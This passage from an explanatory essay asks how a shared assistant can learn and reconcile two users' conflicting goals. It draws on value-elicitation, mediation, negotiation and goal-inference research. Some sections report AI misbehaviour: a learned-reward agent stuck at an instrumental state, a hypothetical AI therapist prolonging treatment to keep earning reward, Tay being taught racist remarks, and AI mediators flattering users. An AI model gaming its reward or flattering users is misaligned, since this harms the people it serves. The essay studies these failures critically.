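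Participants then voted on which values were wiser. The study defines one value as wiser than another if a person who learns to choose by it no longer needs the old one, because the new value clarifies what was important about the old one or balances it with other concerns. GPT-4 wrote short stories about fictional people who moved from one value to another, and each participant read three of them and judged whether the person had become wiser. If a majority agreed, Klingefjord and colleagues linked the two values in what they call a moral graph. In the parenting case, participants agreed that moving from instilling discipline to igniting curiosity made a person wiser, because both aim at a sense of achievement and curiosity is the better way to get there. They judged neither curiosity nor a healthy family environment wiser than the other.

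The finished graph had 85 values and 100 links. To choose the winning values, Klingefjord and colleagues used PageRank, an algorithm for ranking web pages. If some people judge A wiser than B, and others judge D wiser than A, the votes for A also count towards D. Participants took a median of 15 minutes to complete the process, and 89% thought their own value had ended up in a fair position.

### Are conflicts between values illusory?

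Klingefjord and colleagues partly attribute their success to value conflicts being "often illusory". They say one side may be defending a slogan instead of a value, or the two values may apply in different contexts. If a conflict is real, people can often agree on a third value that balances the two. A conflict remained unresolved only about 4% of the time. If conflicts between users worked the same way, terminal conflicts would be rare among users of a shared assistant.

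Part of this result follows from the definitions. "Abortion is murder" does not count as a value, so it cannot be part of a conflict of values, however strongly the person who believes it wants to prevent abortions. The chatbot replaces the slogan with something more personal, such as faith or concern for others, which is easier to reconcile with other people's values. Klingefjord and colleagues show that people can describe such a value, but not that they would give up the policy they started with.

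The questions also concerned how a chatbot should give advice. Two people who disagree about abortion can both want ChatGPT to be kind to a frightened girl and help her think. ChatGPT can also follow different values with different users. Ana and Ben can't both get what they want, because the public release either happens on Friday or it doesn't. They might agree that a good assistant listens patiently to everyone and still disagree about what it should do next.

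The votes also depend on the stories. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that a convincing story might sway people. They prompted GPT-4 to write stories that made each change of values look like a plausible gain in wisdom, so participants read a case for moving in one direction. A stronger test would show some participants the opposite story, in which a parent moves from curiosity to discipline, and check whether they reject it. Newer models could interview people better than GPT-4, but they would also write more persuasive stories.

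The 4% also doesn't mean that participants settled the other 96% of possible comparisons. The 85 values form 3,570 pairs, and the graph links 100 of them, or about 3%. Even if the values were divided evenly among the three questions and only those under the same question needed comparing, the links would cover about 9% of the pairs. Many of the unlinked pairs may not conflict, but the study doesn't establish that.

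One published interview shows how a conflict can go unrecorded. A Christian participant wrote that a girl should not have an abortion because it would be murder. After several questions, the chatbot offered her a card called "Religious Adherence", which told ChatGPT to help users follow their religious beliefs. She accepted it for Christians, but said that encouraging a Muslim or a Buddhist in their faith would violate her own. The chatbot replied that the card would not guide interactions with all users, although the study was meant to build a shared set of values for ChatGPT. She objected again, then accepted the card "only with fellow Christians", and the chatbot ended the interview. The card does not include her condition, which was the part of her answer that conflicted with other people's values.

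Klingefjord and colleagues overstate how far participants came to agree. In their appendix, they describe the 89% as the share of people with a "less wise" value who endorsed the winning value ahead of their own. In the main text, it is the share of participants who thought their value's position was fair, which they could think while still preferring their own value.

The interviews are good evidence that a language model can get most people from a slogan to a more personal reason in a few minutes. Participants recognised themselves in the results, and those whose first messages were the most ideological felt as well represented as the rest. An assistant could borrow these questions, but it should leave out the filter. Ana's demonstration is only an instrumental goal, so an assistant that applied the filter would discard it and look for something she cherishes, such as pride in good work.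 That would be closer to a terminal goal, but it would not help the assistant decide whether to suggest a private build.

### What mediators find out by asking

Klingefjord and colleagues never put two people with conflicting requests in the same conversation. Mediators do this every day, and the Maryland courts have studied which of their techniques help. For Maryland Judiciary's *Effectiveness of Mediator Strategies in Custody Mediation*, trained observers watched 135 child custody cases with 270 participants and recorded what the mediators did. The researchers sorted the mediators' behaviour into four groups, and measured how the share of each was related to the outcome:

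| Strategy | What the mediator does | What was more likely when mediators used more of it |
|---|---|---|
| Reflecting | Repeats back emotions and interests, asks open-ended questions | Parents felt that the other had understood them, but were less likely to reach an agreement |
| Eliciting | Asks for possible solutions and how they might work | Parents reached an agreement and became clearer about what they wanted |
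| Telling | Offers opinions and solutions | No significant effect |
| Directing | Enforces guidelines, argues for one parent's ideas | Parents felt less respected, and filed more adversarial motions within a year |

Mediators use "eliciting" more narrowly than decision analysts do, to mean asking people to suggest solutions rather than asking about their goals. Reflecting, which concentrates on interests, is closer to laddering, and it was the strategy that made agreement less likely. But asking for solutions also brought out goals, since parents were more likely to say that the underlying issues had come out. A parent who explains why a weekend arrangement won't work has to mention what it would interfere with. The assistant could likewise ask Ben what would make him comfortable with Ana showing the client the new version on Saturday. He may well reply that he doesn't mind as long as no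 paying customer can open it, which nearly describes the private build.

The researchers observed the mediators' strategies rather than assigning them, so it is unclear what caused what. Mediators may reflect emotions more when parents are angry, and anger makes agreement less likely. They may also ask for solutions when the parents are already close to a deal. A second Maryland study, the Administrative Office of the Courts' *What Works in District Court Day of Trial Mediation* (2016), addressed the first problem by generally adjusting for how complex each case was and how hostile the participants were. Asking for solutions was again the only strategy linked to reaching an agreement, and people whose mediators did more of it were less likely to return to court within 12 months to have the agreement enforced. Reflecting had no significant link with agreement. But adjusting for hostility can't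 rule out that mediators asked for solutions because a session was already going well.

A wider review gives a less definite picture. Wissler (2017), in *Report of the Task Force on Research on Mediator Techniques*, examined 47 studies for the American Bar Association and concluded that no kind of mediator action has the same effect everywhere. In a later presentation, *2017 Report of the ABA Section of Dispute Resolution Task Force* (Wissler, 2018), she counted the effects that the studies had reported:

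| Mediator's action | Settlement: less likely / no effect / more likely | People's views and relationships: worse / no effect / better |
|---|---|---|
| Asking for suggestions or solutions | 0 / 2 / 4 | 0 / 3 / 2 |
| Attending to emotions and relationships | 2 / 4 / 4 | 0 / 5 / 8 |
| Recommending, suggesting or evaluating | 2 / 21 / 19 | 8 / 12 / 7 |
| Pressing or directing | 5 / 14 / 11 | 6 / 6 / 1 |
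| Meeting each side privately during mediation | 1 / 7 / 3 | 4 / 5 / 2 |

Asking for solutions is the only action in the table with no reported harm, but it has few results. Pressing or directing made settlement less likely in 5 of 30 results. If asking for solutions were harmful as often, six independent results would still include no harmful one about a third of the time. The review also does not seem independent of the Maryland research, because it reports effects of asking for solutions on consent orders and enforcement actions, which the Maryland researchers measured. It gives every study equal weight, regardless of rigor.

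The results for private meetings, which mediators call caucuses, suggest a risk for shared assistants, because an assistant that answers Ana and Ben in separate chats is in effect always holding a caucus. In the custody cases, parents who spent a larger share of the mediation in caucus were more likely to say that the mediator had respected them and had not taken sides. But they also became more hopeless about the situation and less likely to believe that there was a range of options. In the District Court cases, more time in caucus was associated with lower satisfaction and more returns to court for enforcement.

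Private conversations worked better at the start. Wissler found that meetings before mediation increased settlement when mediators used them to build trust, but not when they used them to get people to accept proposals. This fits Bond and colleagues' advice to ask each person separately before any group discussion. The assistant could ask Ana and Ben for their reasons in private. If both agree to share them, it could then discuss the reasons and the possible plans with the two of them together.

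The assistant should also ask for their ideas before offering its own. In the District Court cases, participants whose mediators had offered more opinions and solutions were less likely to say, several months later, that the outcome was working. If neither Ana nor Ben knows that their software allows a private build, the assistant has to mention it, but it can present the build as a possibility for them to change rather than a recommendation.

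### Answers that mislead

People can usually give a reason when asked, even if it isn't why they acted. Ben may have asked for Monday out of habit and may think of the customers only when the assistant asks him why. It is harder to make up an answer about what he has done before. The assistant could ask what happened the last time the team released software before a weekend, much as Klingefjord and colleagues' chatbot asks for stories about past choices. If Ben approved three Friday releases last month without mentioning the customers, something else is probably bothering him about this one.

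The assistant can also use a user's stated reason to predict which alternatives the user would accept. If Ana wants Friday only for the demonstration, she should be satisfied with a private build that works on Saturday. If she turns it down, she may have made up the reason, or forgotten another one that matters as much. The assistant should ask what the build lacks instead of telling her that it meets her goal. Some users misreport their goals to gain an advantage, and asking good questions will not prevent that.

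An interviewer can also suggest answers to people. In the published interview, the chatbot asked the Christian participant whether consulting the Bible helped her feel more confident in her decisions and more aligned with her values. She agreed with both suggestions, repeating them almost word for word. Her card mentions "feelings of loyalty and blessing", though she had described feeling scared and worried. She approved the card apart from her condition about other religions, but it is easier to approve a flattering description than to correct it.

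A shared assistant has particular reason to be careful about how it asks, because it may have read Ana's message before it talks to Ben. The language models in Li and colleagues' bargaining experiment read some of their own priorities into other people's words, and an assistant already considering the private build could do the same. If it asks Ben, "You just don't want customers to see it, do you?", he may simply agree. An open question, such as "What would go wrong if we released on Friday?", lets him name a problem that the private build would not solve, such as having nobody available over the weekend to answer the client's questions.

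Some answers are true but too abstract to guide a choice. If Ben says he wants the team to look professional, the assistant can't tell whether a private build would satisfy him. Asking why again would make this worse, because the next answer is likely to be even more general. The assistant should ask something more concrete, such as what an unprofessional weekend would look like, or describe two plans and ask which he would be happier to defend to a customer.

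### When to stop asking

The assistant can stop asking why once it finds a plan that seems to satisfy both users' reasons. Asking whether they would accept the plan is then more useful. Asking Ana about her budget or her pride in her work doesn't help if every plausible answer would lead the assistant to do the same thing.

If the assistant hasn't found a plan, it should keep asking only while the answers help it rank plans or think of new ones. It is clearer when to stop asking how to achieve a goal. By van Lamsweerde's rule, the assistant can stop once each part of the plan is something a particular person or program can do. It should also check that those people are willing.

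A user may answer "I just want it", either because they want the thing for its own sake or because they are tired of answering questions. To find out which, the assistant can offer one concrete substitute and see whether they are interested. Suppose Ana says she wants a public launch on Friday because she has looked forward to it for months, and she does not care about a private build. The assistant should then accept the launch as a goal and stop looking for a further reason.

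## Inferring goals from what users choose

An assistant can also learn about its users by watching what they choose instead of asking them questions. This takes none of their time and avoids made-up reasons, but it doesn't show what goal a choice was meant to serve.

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives the example of Alice, whose AI assistant sees her choose vegetables over ice cream. If she enjoys vegetables more, the assistant should cook them more often, but if she dislikes them and eats them for her health, it should look for healthier ice cream. To tell which is true, the assistant would have to see a choice that separates taste from health, such as one between vegetables and an ice cream that Alice believes is just as healthy, because repeats of the original choice would fit both explanations.

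The usual method of learning goals from choices, reward learning, doesn't look for such cases. People compare pairs of short sequences of behaviour, and a program gives every situation a score so that the sequences they preferred have higher totals. The program would score eating vegetables highly whether Alice likes them or not.

### Reward and value

Marklund and colleagues describe the world as a set of states that an AI agent moves between. The reward r of a state is how good it is for the person in itself. Its value V* is how good it is to be there given what can come next. They calculate this value as the expected sum of future rewards under the best policy, with the best achievable average reward subtracted from each. A terminal goal has a high reward, while an instrumental goal can have a high value even if its reward is low or negative.

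A learned reward r̂ conflates the two if it is a blend of them, apart from a change of scale:

c r̂ + k = (1 − β) r + β V*

Here c is positive, k is any constant, and β, the degree of conflation, is above 0 and at most 1.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy's main example has three states: a common state with a reward of 0, a means with a reward of −1, and an end with a reward of 20. An agent that tries to leave the common state has a 1% chance per step of reaching the means. From there it can stay or move on to the end, which always leads back to the common state. A full round takes 102 steps on average (100 in the common state and one in each of the others) and earns 20 − 1 = 19, so the right policy averages about 0.19 per step. The 2025 version of the paper gives the general formula as ε(M − 1)/(1 + 2ε), where M is the reward at the end and ε is the chance of leaving the common state.

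Now suppose the learned reward is correct except that it gives the means 1 instead of −1:

| Policy | Average learned reward | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Go through the means to the end, then start again | 0.21 | 0.19 |
| Go to the means and stay there | 1 | −1 |
| Stay in the common state | 0 | 0 |

An agent that maximises the learned reward stays at the means forever, which is the worst possible result for the person, even though the error in the learned reward is small. If the common state has a value of 0, the end has a value of 19.8 and the means 18.6, because the means is only one step from the end. Blending in about 10% of these values turns the −1 into a 1, and anything above about 6% would keep the agent at the means.

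The failure depends on the end being rare. Marklund and colleagues' diagram uses a 1-in-15 chance of leaving the common state, so a round takes 17 steps on average, and the right policy earns a true average reward of 1.12 per step. If the learned reward at the means is 1, going round earns a learned reward of 21/17, or 1.24 per step. This beats staying put, so the agent behaves correctly. The learned reward at the means would have to exceed 1.25 for the agent to stay put.

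### What the theorems show

Marklund and colleagues prove three theorems. The first is that any fixed degree of conflation, however slight, leads to the worst result in the three-state example if the end is rewarding enough and rare enough.

A program can conflate reward with value if it makes a wrong assumption about how people choose. Suppose people compare single steps from the same starting point and consider where each step leads, but the program assumes that they care only about immediate reward. If the comparisons link all the states, then with unlimited data the program learns the value function itself, up to a constant. From longer sequences, it would learn a mixture of reward and value.

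The third theorem applies the second to the example and shows that an agent trained this way gets stuck at the means for almost any end worth reaching. With a 1% chance of leaving the common state, this happens whenever the end reward is above about 1.01.

These proofs of failure cover only the three-state example, but Marklund and colleagues expect similar failures wherever the agent can't visit the high-reward states often but can easily visit some state with high value and poor reward repeatedly. They cite an earlier experiment with the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, in which the player has to cross a ladder to get a key. The learned reward rose as the agent climbed, and the agent stayed on the top rung. They also imagine an AI therapist for patients who wash their hands compulsively. Therapists ask such patients to delay washing for a minute, then for longer and longer. An AI that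 had learned to value the first step might ask for one-minute delays indefinitely, since a cured patient would leave and the AI would receive no more reward.

People have many goals of this kind at work. Ana's client might sign a contract once a year, but an assistant could schedule a demonstration every week. If it had learned to treat demonstrations as good in themselves, it might fill her calendar with them and never send the contract.

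Some rewards that reflect people's foresight avoid this damage. Marklund and colleagues note that a reward measuring how much worse each action is than the best one available would leave the best policy unchanged. But in other researchers' experiments, agents did poorly when the learned reward only approximated that measure.

### Two users whose choices look like ends

Marklund and colleagues consider only one person, so applying their result to two users is an inference. Suppose the assistant has seen Ana approve Friday releases for months, always before a client demonstration, and Ben hold his releases until Monday. If it treats these choices as terminal goals, it concludes that Ana wants new software released on Fridays and Ben wants it released on Mondays. No plan could satisfy both goals, even with a second server or a larger budget. The ordered test would therefore falsely indicate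 a terminal conflict.

Conflating means with ends causes this mistake only when a plan is new to the users. By the second theorem, a program with enough data learns the value of every option, and the private build has a high value for both users. If Ana and Ben had often chosen private builds, the assistant would know that they liked them, even without knowing why. But it can judge a new plan only by how closely it resembles their past choices, and a private build resembles neither a public release on Friday nor one on Monday. Treating means as ends therefore makes the assistant overlook joint plans that nobody has tried, which are the ones users most need help to find.

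### When users gain by misleading the assistant

If users know that the assistant learns from their choices, they may choose differently to influence it. Researchers study this using assistance games, in which a machine tries to maximise a person's payoff but has to learn that payoff from the person's actions. A single person has no reason to mislead it. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) extends the game to several people, whose payoffs the machine adds together. Each person still cares only about their own payoff, so they no longer all want the machine to learn the true payoffs.

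Suppose the assistant decides how long to test each release by averaging the hours that Ana and Ben spend testing their own projects. Ana thinks 4 hours is right and Ben thinks 6. If Ben tests for 6 hours, Ana can bring the average down to 4 by testing for only 2. Ben can then raise it to 6 by testing for 10. If nobody can test for less than 0 hours or more than 10, Ana ends up at 0 and Ben at 10. The assistant settles on 5 hours, just as it would have if both had been honest, but the disagreement looks five times as large as it is.

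Follett's wage negotiators exaggerated their demands for the same reason. Fickinger and colleagues showed that people can also exaggerate through their behaviour. They took a standard learning method that pools everyone's demonstrations and wrote a program to calculate how one person should mislead it. In a simulated grid, misleading the method benefited that person when the other person wanted something very different, but honesty was best when their preferences were similar.

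A better algorithm can't remove the problem entirely. The philosopher Allan Gibbard proved that any method in which no one can gain by lying must let one person decide, allow only two outcomes, or pick at random between methods of these kinds.

Gibbard's theorem assumes that people lose nothing by misleading the machine. Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020), in a revised paper also titled *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, proposed learning from work whose results matter to the people doing it. They call such a mechanism collegial. Suppose a person makes a single choice, their payoffs are whole numbers from 0 to 10, and the result of their own work counts for more than ten times as much as what the machine does later. They would then lose more than 10 by choosing anything but their favourite and gain at most 10 by influencing the machine, so they have no reason to mislead it.

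A smaller penalty for dishonest choices also makes them less attractive. Suppose three people vote on three options, with ties broken at random. If the other two voters are split between your second and third choices, an honest vote produces a three-way tie, while a vote for your second choice makes it win. If votes affect only the outcome, a third of possible sets of payoffs give someone a reason to vote dishonestly in some situation. If voters also receive the payoff of whatever they vote for, the share falls to a ninth.

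The revised paper applies this to Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016. Pranksters taught it to make racist remarks in less than a day. Fickinger and colleagues argue that this would not have happened if Tay had learned from people's work accounts, where such remarks would have had consequences for them. By the same reasoning, Ana's and Ben's real releases are better evidence than ratings they click to train the assistant. But the assistant may act on what it learns for years, so a user could easily gain more from influencing its later decisions than they lose by making a few insincere choices.

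Honest choices also leave out a lot of information. If two people value three options at (0.6, 0.4, 0) and (0, 0.4, 0.6), the middle option has the highest total, 0.8, but neither would choose it first, so an assistant that saw only their first choices would miss it. Fickinger and colleagues propose letting each person benefit from an option only the first time they pick it, so that they work down their list and reveal their whole ranking. In the worst case, the ratio of the best possible total to the expected total grows no faster than √(m log m), where m is the number of options. The full ranking still wouldn't show why Ana ranks a Friday release first. People are more likely to show what they would really choose when they have to give something up to choose it, but they may be choosing a means to another goal.

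The same problem arises when developers train language models on people's ratings. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) shows that one strategic person among k can substantially distort what a model learns, and that any method immune to such strategies must perform k times worse than the best policy. The paper proposes a cautious method based on medians, which is approximately immune and approaches the best policy as the numbers of people and samples grow. If a third colleague wanted 7 hours of testing, the median of 4, 6 and 7 would be 6, and Ana couldn't lower it by pretending to want 0. With only two users, the median is the same as the average, so it wouldn't protect Ana and Ben.

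Users may also be able to sway the assistant without misstating their goals. Yang and colleagues warn that without an explicit rule for settling conflicts, a model may favour assertive wording or the roles that appear most often. If so, Ben could gain an advantage over Ana just by insisting.

### How well language models infer goals

Recent tests suggest that language models can often work out what people haven't said, but not reliably. In Qian, Liu and colleagues' *UserBench* (2025), a simulated traveller hints at preferences instead of stating them, for example by mentioning a packed schedule when they want direct flights. On average, the models' answers fitted everything the traveller wanted only 20% of the time. In the main test, even the best model, Claude-4-Sonnet, uncovered only 26% of the preferences by asking, though newer models may well do better.

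*ProactBench* (Harfi, Salimi and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude-Opus-4.7, on needs that people imply in conversation. The best model passed 73% of the tests that depended on a single detail mentioned early on. Models did much worse once the user had signalled that the task was finished, and the best passed 37%. In one such conversation, a user who has finished preparing an installation mentions loading the car. A good reply suggests packing in reverse order, so the equipment needed first comes out first. People seem to want this kind of help. When one model wrote replies with and without the scoring guide for these tests, human raters preferred the guided reply in 80% of the comparisons in which they had a preference.

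Other tests use actions instead of conversation. Gusmão, Oren and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models*, gave models some of the steps in a plan and a list of possible goals, about 14 on average. They compared the models with a classical program that works out which steps each goal requires and counts how many have occurred. The table gives the percentage of problems in which the true goal was among the top choices:

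| Share of steps seen | GPT-4o | GPT-5.4 | GPT-OSS-20B | Classical program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 44 | 47 | 67 | 45 |
| 50% | 36 | 45 | 77 | 69 |
| 100% | 45 | 79 | 97 | 99 |

The scores in the top row overstate how well the language models did, because the models could name several goals as equally likely. After seeing a tenth of the steps, GPT-5.4 named between four and five goals on average. GPT-4o barely improved even after seeing all the steps, so it was probably relying on which goals seemed plausible in general rather than on what the person had done.

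A model can also identify a user's habits through common sense rather than by learning from the user's behaviour. In *Inferring the Unspoken*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested whether models could learn household habits from three examples of a person's behaviour. Given written logs of the actions, GPT-5.5 identified the right habit 85% of the time. For habits about where things go or how to handle them, it scored 92% with the examples and 82% without them. For habits about the order of tasks, which are harder to guess, the examples raised its score from 19% to 78%. Gemini-3.1-Pro, working from video, identified 58% of habits overall. Stating the habit before making a plan cut GPT-5.5's planning errors by about half.

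None of these tests checks whether a model can tell a means from an end. "Wash fruit before cutting it" counts as correct whether the person fears germs or enjoys the routine. UserBench works in the opposite direction, since the traveller hints at the reason (a packed schedule) and the model has to find the means (a direct flight).

In *Do You Even Know What I Want?*, Sikes and Sreedharan (2026) gave models a person's plan for solving a puzzle and had them work out which of its results the person wanted and which were by-products. On average, the models found exactly the right set in well under half of the cases, and none asked a question unless told to. Asking questions helped in some puzzles and hurt in others. With the same wording in the final prompt, Gemma-4-26B rose from 13% to 42% on puzzles about stacking blocks, while Qwen3.5-27B fell from 52% to 37% on puzzles about planetary rovers.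 When Qwen asked questions, 36% of its answers included added goals that the person didn't have, up from 11%. Another language model played the person and sometimes gave misleading answers, so real users might be more helpful. The models tested were also fairly small, and all five sets of tests involved only one user at a time.

### When choices and words disagree

*Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) compared how well people's choices and their written instructions predict what they choose later. In the study, 267 people chose between 13 pairs of lotteries, wrote instructions for an AI agent that would choose for them, and then made 13 more choices. Claude Opus 4.5 predicted 74% of the later choices from the earlier ones and 71% from the instructions, compared with 65% with no information about the person. Two well-chosen earlier choices were as informative as the instructions.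 The comparison somewhat favours choices because it treats a person's later choices as the truth, even though someone who wrote "avoid big risks" and then gambled may have meant what they wrote.

Claude made different predictions from the two sources in 25% of cases, and GPT-5.4 did in 28%. Given both sources, Claude followed the instructions in 67% of these cases and GPT-5.4 in 49%, so how much weight a user's words get may depend on which model runs the assistant. Letting users decide which source to trust may not help much, because only 56% of the people for whom one source worked better picked it, which is not significantly better than chance.

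The assistant can't learn why Ana wants a Friday release just by watching her, so it needs her to explain. People find it harder to describe how they weigh one consideration against another, and their choices may be a better guide to that. If Ana names two goals, the assistant can use her past decisions to estimate how much of one she would give up for the other.

If Ana's choices and words point to different goals, the assistant shouldn't average them. Suppose she says she wants Friday releases only for demonstrations, but she has approved three in weeks when she had no client to see. She may have a second goal or a habit, or she may not have known she had another option. The assistant can describe what it noticed and ask what those three releases were for. Stating its guess lets her correct it, and a model may describe a pattern better than she can. In Ellis and Huang's experiment, descriptions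 that Claude wrote from people's choices predicted 73% of their later choices, better than the people's own instructions did. Offering her a private build in a week without a demonstration would also help show whether she values the public launch for itself.

Sometimes users describe their goals accurately but make choices that don't serve them. Ben may say that he wants his weekends free and still approve Friday releases that keep him working until Sunday. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes that a system should avoid worsening such inner conflicts and help people deliberate or commit to choices that serve their deeper values. The assistant could point out the pattern and offer to hold his releases after Thursday unless he overrides it. But it should let Ben decide on that rule, because he may think some releases are worth a weekend.

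## Finding a plan that serves everyone, and what to do when there is none

Even when the assistant knows what Ana and Ben want, it still has to think of an action that gives it to both of them. Negotiation research offers a list of places to look. Pruitt (1983), in *Achieving Integrative Agreements*, described five routes to an agreement that reconciles both sides' interests:

| Route | How it works | Example |
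|---|---|---|
| Expanding the pie | Find more of what both sides are competing for | The team rents a second test server for Friday night |
| Logrolling | Each side gives way on the issues it cares less about | Ana picks the release date, and Ben picks the next feature |
| Nonspecific compensation | One side gets what it wants and repays the other in some unrelated way | Ana gets the server and takes over Ben's next weekend on call |
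| Cost cutting | One side gets what it wants, and the other's costs shrink or disappear | The team releases on Friday, with a switch that returns customers to the old version after a crash |
| Bridging | A new option meets the most important interest behind the demands | The private build |

According to Pruitt, negotiators usually need to know something about the interests behind the proposals before they can cut costs or bridge. The other routes require less information. To rent a second server, the assistant only has to know that both users want one. To arrange a trade, it has to know how much each issue matters to each user, but not why. It can therefore still try these routes if Ben refuses to explain his reasons.

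Some of these agreements leave the conflict in place. Once Ana has a private build, she no longer cares about Friday. But if she takes over Ben's weekend on call, he still wants the server and has only accepted something else in its place. Compensation can therefore settle a terminal conflict too.

Pruitt thought that people do best when they hold on to their aspirations but work together to find ways to meet them. *Negotiating Deals and Settling Conflict Can Create Value for Both Sides* (De Dreu, 2014) cites a meta-analysis that supports this, in which negotiators reached more mutually beneficial agreements when they cared strongly about both their own results and the other side's. If the assistant persuaded Ana to settle for screenshots straight away, the argument would end sooner, but nobody would look for the private build.

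### A trade with numbers

Hale and Gratch (2026), in *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*, used a dispute that shows how a trade works and how it can go wrong. A buyer ordered a basketball jersey for a sick nephew and believes that the wrong one arrived. The seller says the buyer misread the listing, and each has posted a bad review of the other. People playing the seller divided 100 points among the issues according to how much each mattered to them. Hale and Gratch gave the buyer a fixed set of points, based on averages from an earlier study. Leaving out apologies and rounding the sellers' averages, the values are:

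| Issue | Worth to the buyer | Worth to the seller |
|---|---|---|
| Refund | 57 for a full refund | 39 for no refund |
| Buyer's review of the seller | 14 if it stays | 30 if it goes |
| Seller's review of the buyer | 16 if it goes | 16 if it stays |

Suppose they discuss only the refund and the buyer's review. If they agree on a partial refund, which gives each of them half their points for the refund, and toss a coin over the review, the buyer expects 28.5 + 7 = 35.5 points and the seller 19.5 + 15 = 34.5. The obvious trade is a full refund in return for removing the review, because the buyer cares about the refund four times as much as the review, while the seller cares about the two almost equally. This trade gives the buyer 57 points and the seller 30, which raises the total from 70 to 87. An assistant that looked only at the total would recommend it, but the seller should refuse because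 30 is less than the 34.5 they could expect from the partial refund and coin toss.

Adding the seller's review to the discussion solves the problem:

| Agreement | Buyer | Seller |
|---|---|---|
| Partial refund, coin toss over each review | 43.5 | 42.5 |
| Full refund, buyer's review goes, seller's review stays | 57 | 46 |

The seller's review is worth 16 points to both sides, so trading it creates no value, but it can still compensate the seller for the refund. If the two had already agreed to remove that review, they would have had nothing left to make up for the refund. De Dreu therefore recommends offers that cover many issues at once over settling one issue at a time.

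The improvement is smaller than it looks. The seller could get at most 85 points from these issues, so 46 points gives the agreement a score of 0.54 on the scale used for Ana and Ben, barely above the 0.5 expected from a coin toss.

### Changing a goal or avoiding the clash

Requirements engineers have further tactics for divergences, where goals conflict only in particular circumstances. *Structural Similarity of Boundary Conditions and an Efficient Local Search Algorithm* (2021) uses the example of a mine pump that should run when the water is high, to prevent a flood, and stay off when there is methane in the air.

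*ACoRe* (2023) describes three stages of work on such conflicts. Engineers identify the conditions that cause a conflict, assess how likely and how severe each one is, and then resolve the conflict, perhaps by weakening, strengthening, removing or adding a goal. In the mine, they could weaken the first goal so that the pump runs at high water unless there is methane. The two goals would then be consistent, but the mine could flood while methane is present. They could also make the conflict less likely by ventilating the mine or starting the pump at a lower water level. This may cost money, but it doesn't require weakening either goal.

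For obstacles that prevent a goal from being met, van Lamsweerde lists several kinds of remedy, and most of them would also help if Ana's client signed a contract on Saturday and became a paying customer with untested code. Besides delaying the start of the contract, the team could:

- weaken Ben's goal, by exempting a customer who knows that the code is untested
- limit the damage, by having an engineer on call for that client
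- restore Ana's goal later, by closing the build on Saturday and reopening it after testing on Monday.

In 2001 van Lamsweerde considered the choice among such alternatives largely an open problem. A sensible rule for a shared assistant is to look first for a way to avoid the clash, since then nobody has to give anything up. If someone's goal has to be weakened, that person should decide. Ben may be happy to exempt an informed customer, but the assistant can't assume so.

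### What AI mediators have achieved

In 2024 researchers at Google DeepMind published results from the Habermas Machine, which helps groups find common ground on social and political questions. Members write their opinions privately, and the system drafts possible group statements and ranks them by predicting what each member would prefer. Members then criticise the result, and the system revises it. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) recounts that it outperformed human mediators and left groups less divided. The first statements gave majority and minority views weight in proportion to their numbers, but the revised ones tended to give the minority too much.

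These groups had to agree on a statement, which is easier than agreeing on an action because a statement can include the arguments for both Friday and Monday, but the team has to pick one date.

Hale and Gratch's jersey dispute is closer to a shared assistant's problem. In 2025, Hale's group had tested a language model on finished disputes, and outside raters preferred its messages to those of novice human mediators. In the 2026 experiment, 164 people played the seller in live disputes against a buyer run by GPT-4o. Each dispute had a GPT-5 mediator, a novice human mediator, or no mediator.

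| | AI mediator | Human mediator | No mediator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disputes | 55 | 50 | 59 |
| Ended without agreement | 47% | 58% | 54% |
| Opportunities the mediator used to suggest a trade | 38% | 7% | – |

The difference in agreement rates could easily be due to chance. The AI mediator suggested far more trades than the human mediators did, such as a full refund if the buyer returned the jersey and paid for shipping. When the two sides had very different priorities, AI mediation seemed to produce more joint value than human mediation, though this result fell just short of statistical significance. Sellers also expressed less anger, fear and sadness after the AI's messages than before them. But both kinds of mediator could see the points each side had assigned to the issues, so the experiment tested whether they could use people's priorities, not whether they could discover them.

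Yang and Nyarko (2026), in *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes*, had an AI discover the priorities as well. Pairs of people negotiated the sale of a web domain, one playing a geography teacher who had bought it by mistake and the other a small business owner. In one group, their agreement was final. In the other, GPT-4.1 then interviewed each person in confidence and proposed a new agreement, which replaced the old one only if both accepted. Both people accepted in 65 of 75 pairs. The group with GPT-4.1 rated their satisfaction with the final agreement at 5.64 out of 7, compared with 4.90 in the other group, and also considered it fairer.

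The AI left the price unchanged in 73 of the 75 proposals. It added terms that the negotiators had left out, mostly about when and how to pay and who would handle the transfer. Yang and Nyarko conclude that the AI could routinely find agreements that helped at least one side and harmed neither. Their evidence doesn't quite establish this, because they measured satisfaction, not payoffs. People may accept a clause about payment dates only because it seems harmless. Also, the comparison group wasn't interviewed, so some of the extra satisfaction may have come from the attention of an interview.

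Even so, the acceptance rate is striking compared with earlier attempts at the same idea, which the decision theorist Howard Raiffa proposed in 1985 as a "post-settlement settlement". In a study of a web-based negotiation system called Inspire, 163 pairs reached agreements that left room for improvement. Only 52 of them entered the post-settlement stage, and 21 reached a better agreement. Yang and Nyarko suggest several reasons for the difference. The older systems calculated proposals from preferences that people had stated before negotiating, which had often changed by the end. People also had to start bargaining with each other again, whereas with GPT-4.1 they gave a short interview and then accepted or rejected a proposal.

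One drawback of private interviews with an AI is that they may make the disputed issues seem more important to the people interviewed. Bergen and Kraus (2026), in *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation*, prepared 38 students for a dispute between roommates over chores, guests and quiet hours. Twenty talked to an AI system built on GPT-4o and eighteen to a professional mediator. The AI estimated the students' preferences more accurately than the human mediators did, with a typical error of 0.61 compared with 0.95. But 37% of its messages contained affirming remarks, about twice the rate for the human mediators. After the interviews, the importance students gave the disputed issues rose by 0.20 on a five-point scale among those who had talked to the AI and fell by 0.36 among those who had talked to a person.

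The groups were small, but the pattern is worrying for a shared assistant. If it tells Ana in one chat that her deadline is reasonable and Ben in another that his caution is admirable, both may become less willing to consider the private build. Bergen and Kraus later instructed the AI to challenge vague answers and ask what the roommates might think, which cut the affirming messages to 17%.

### Proposing a plan without disclosing the reasons

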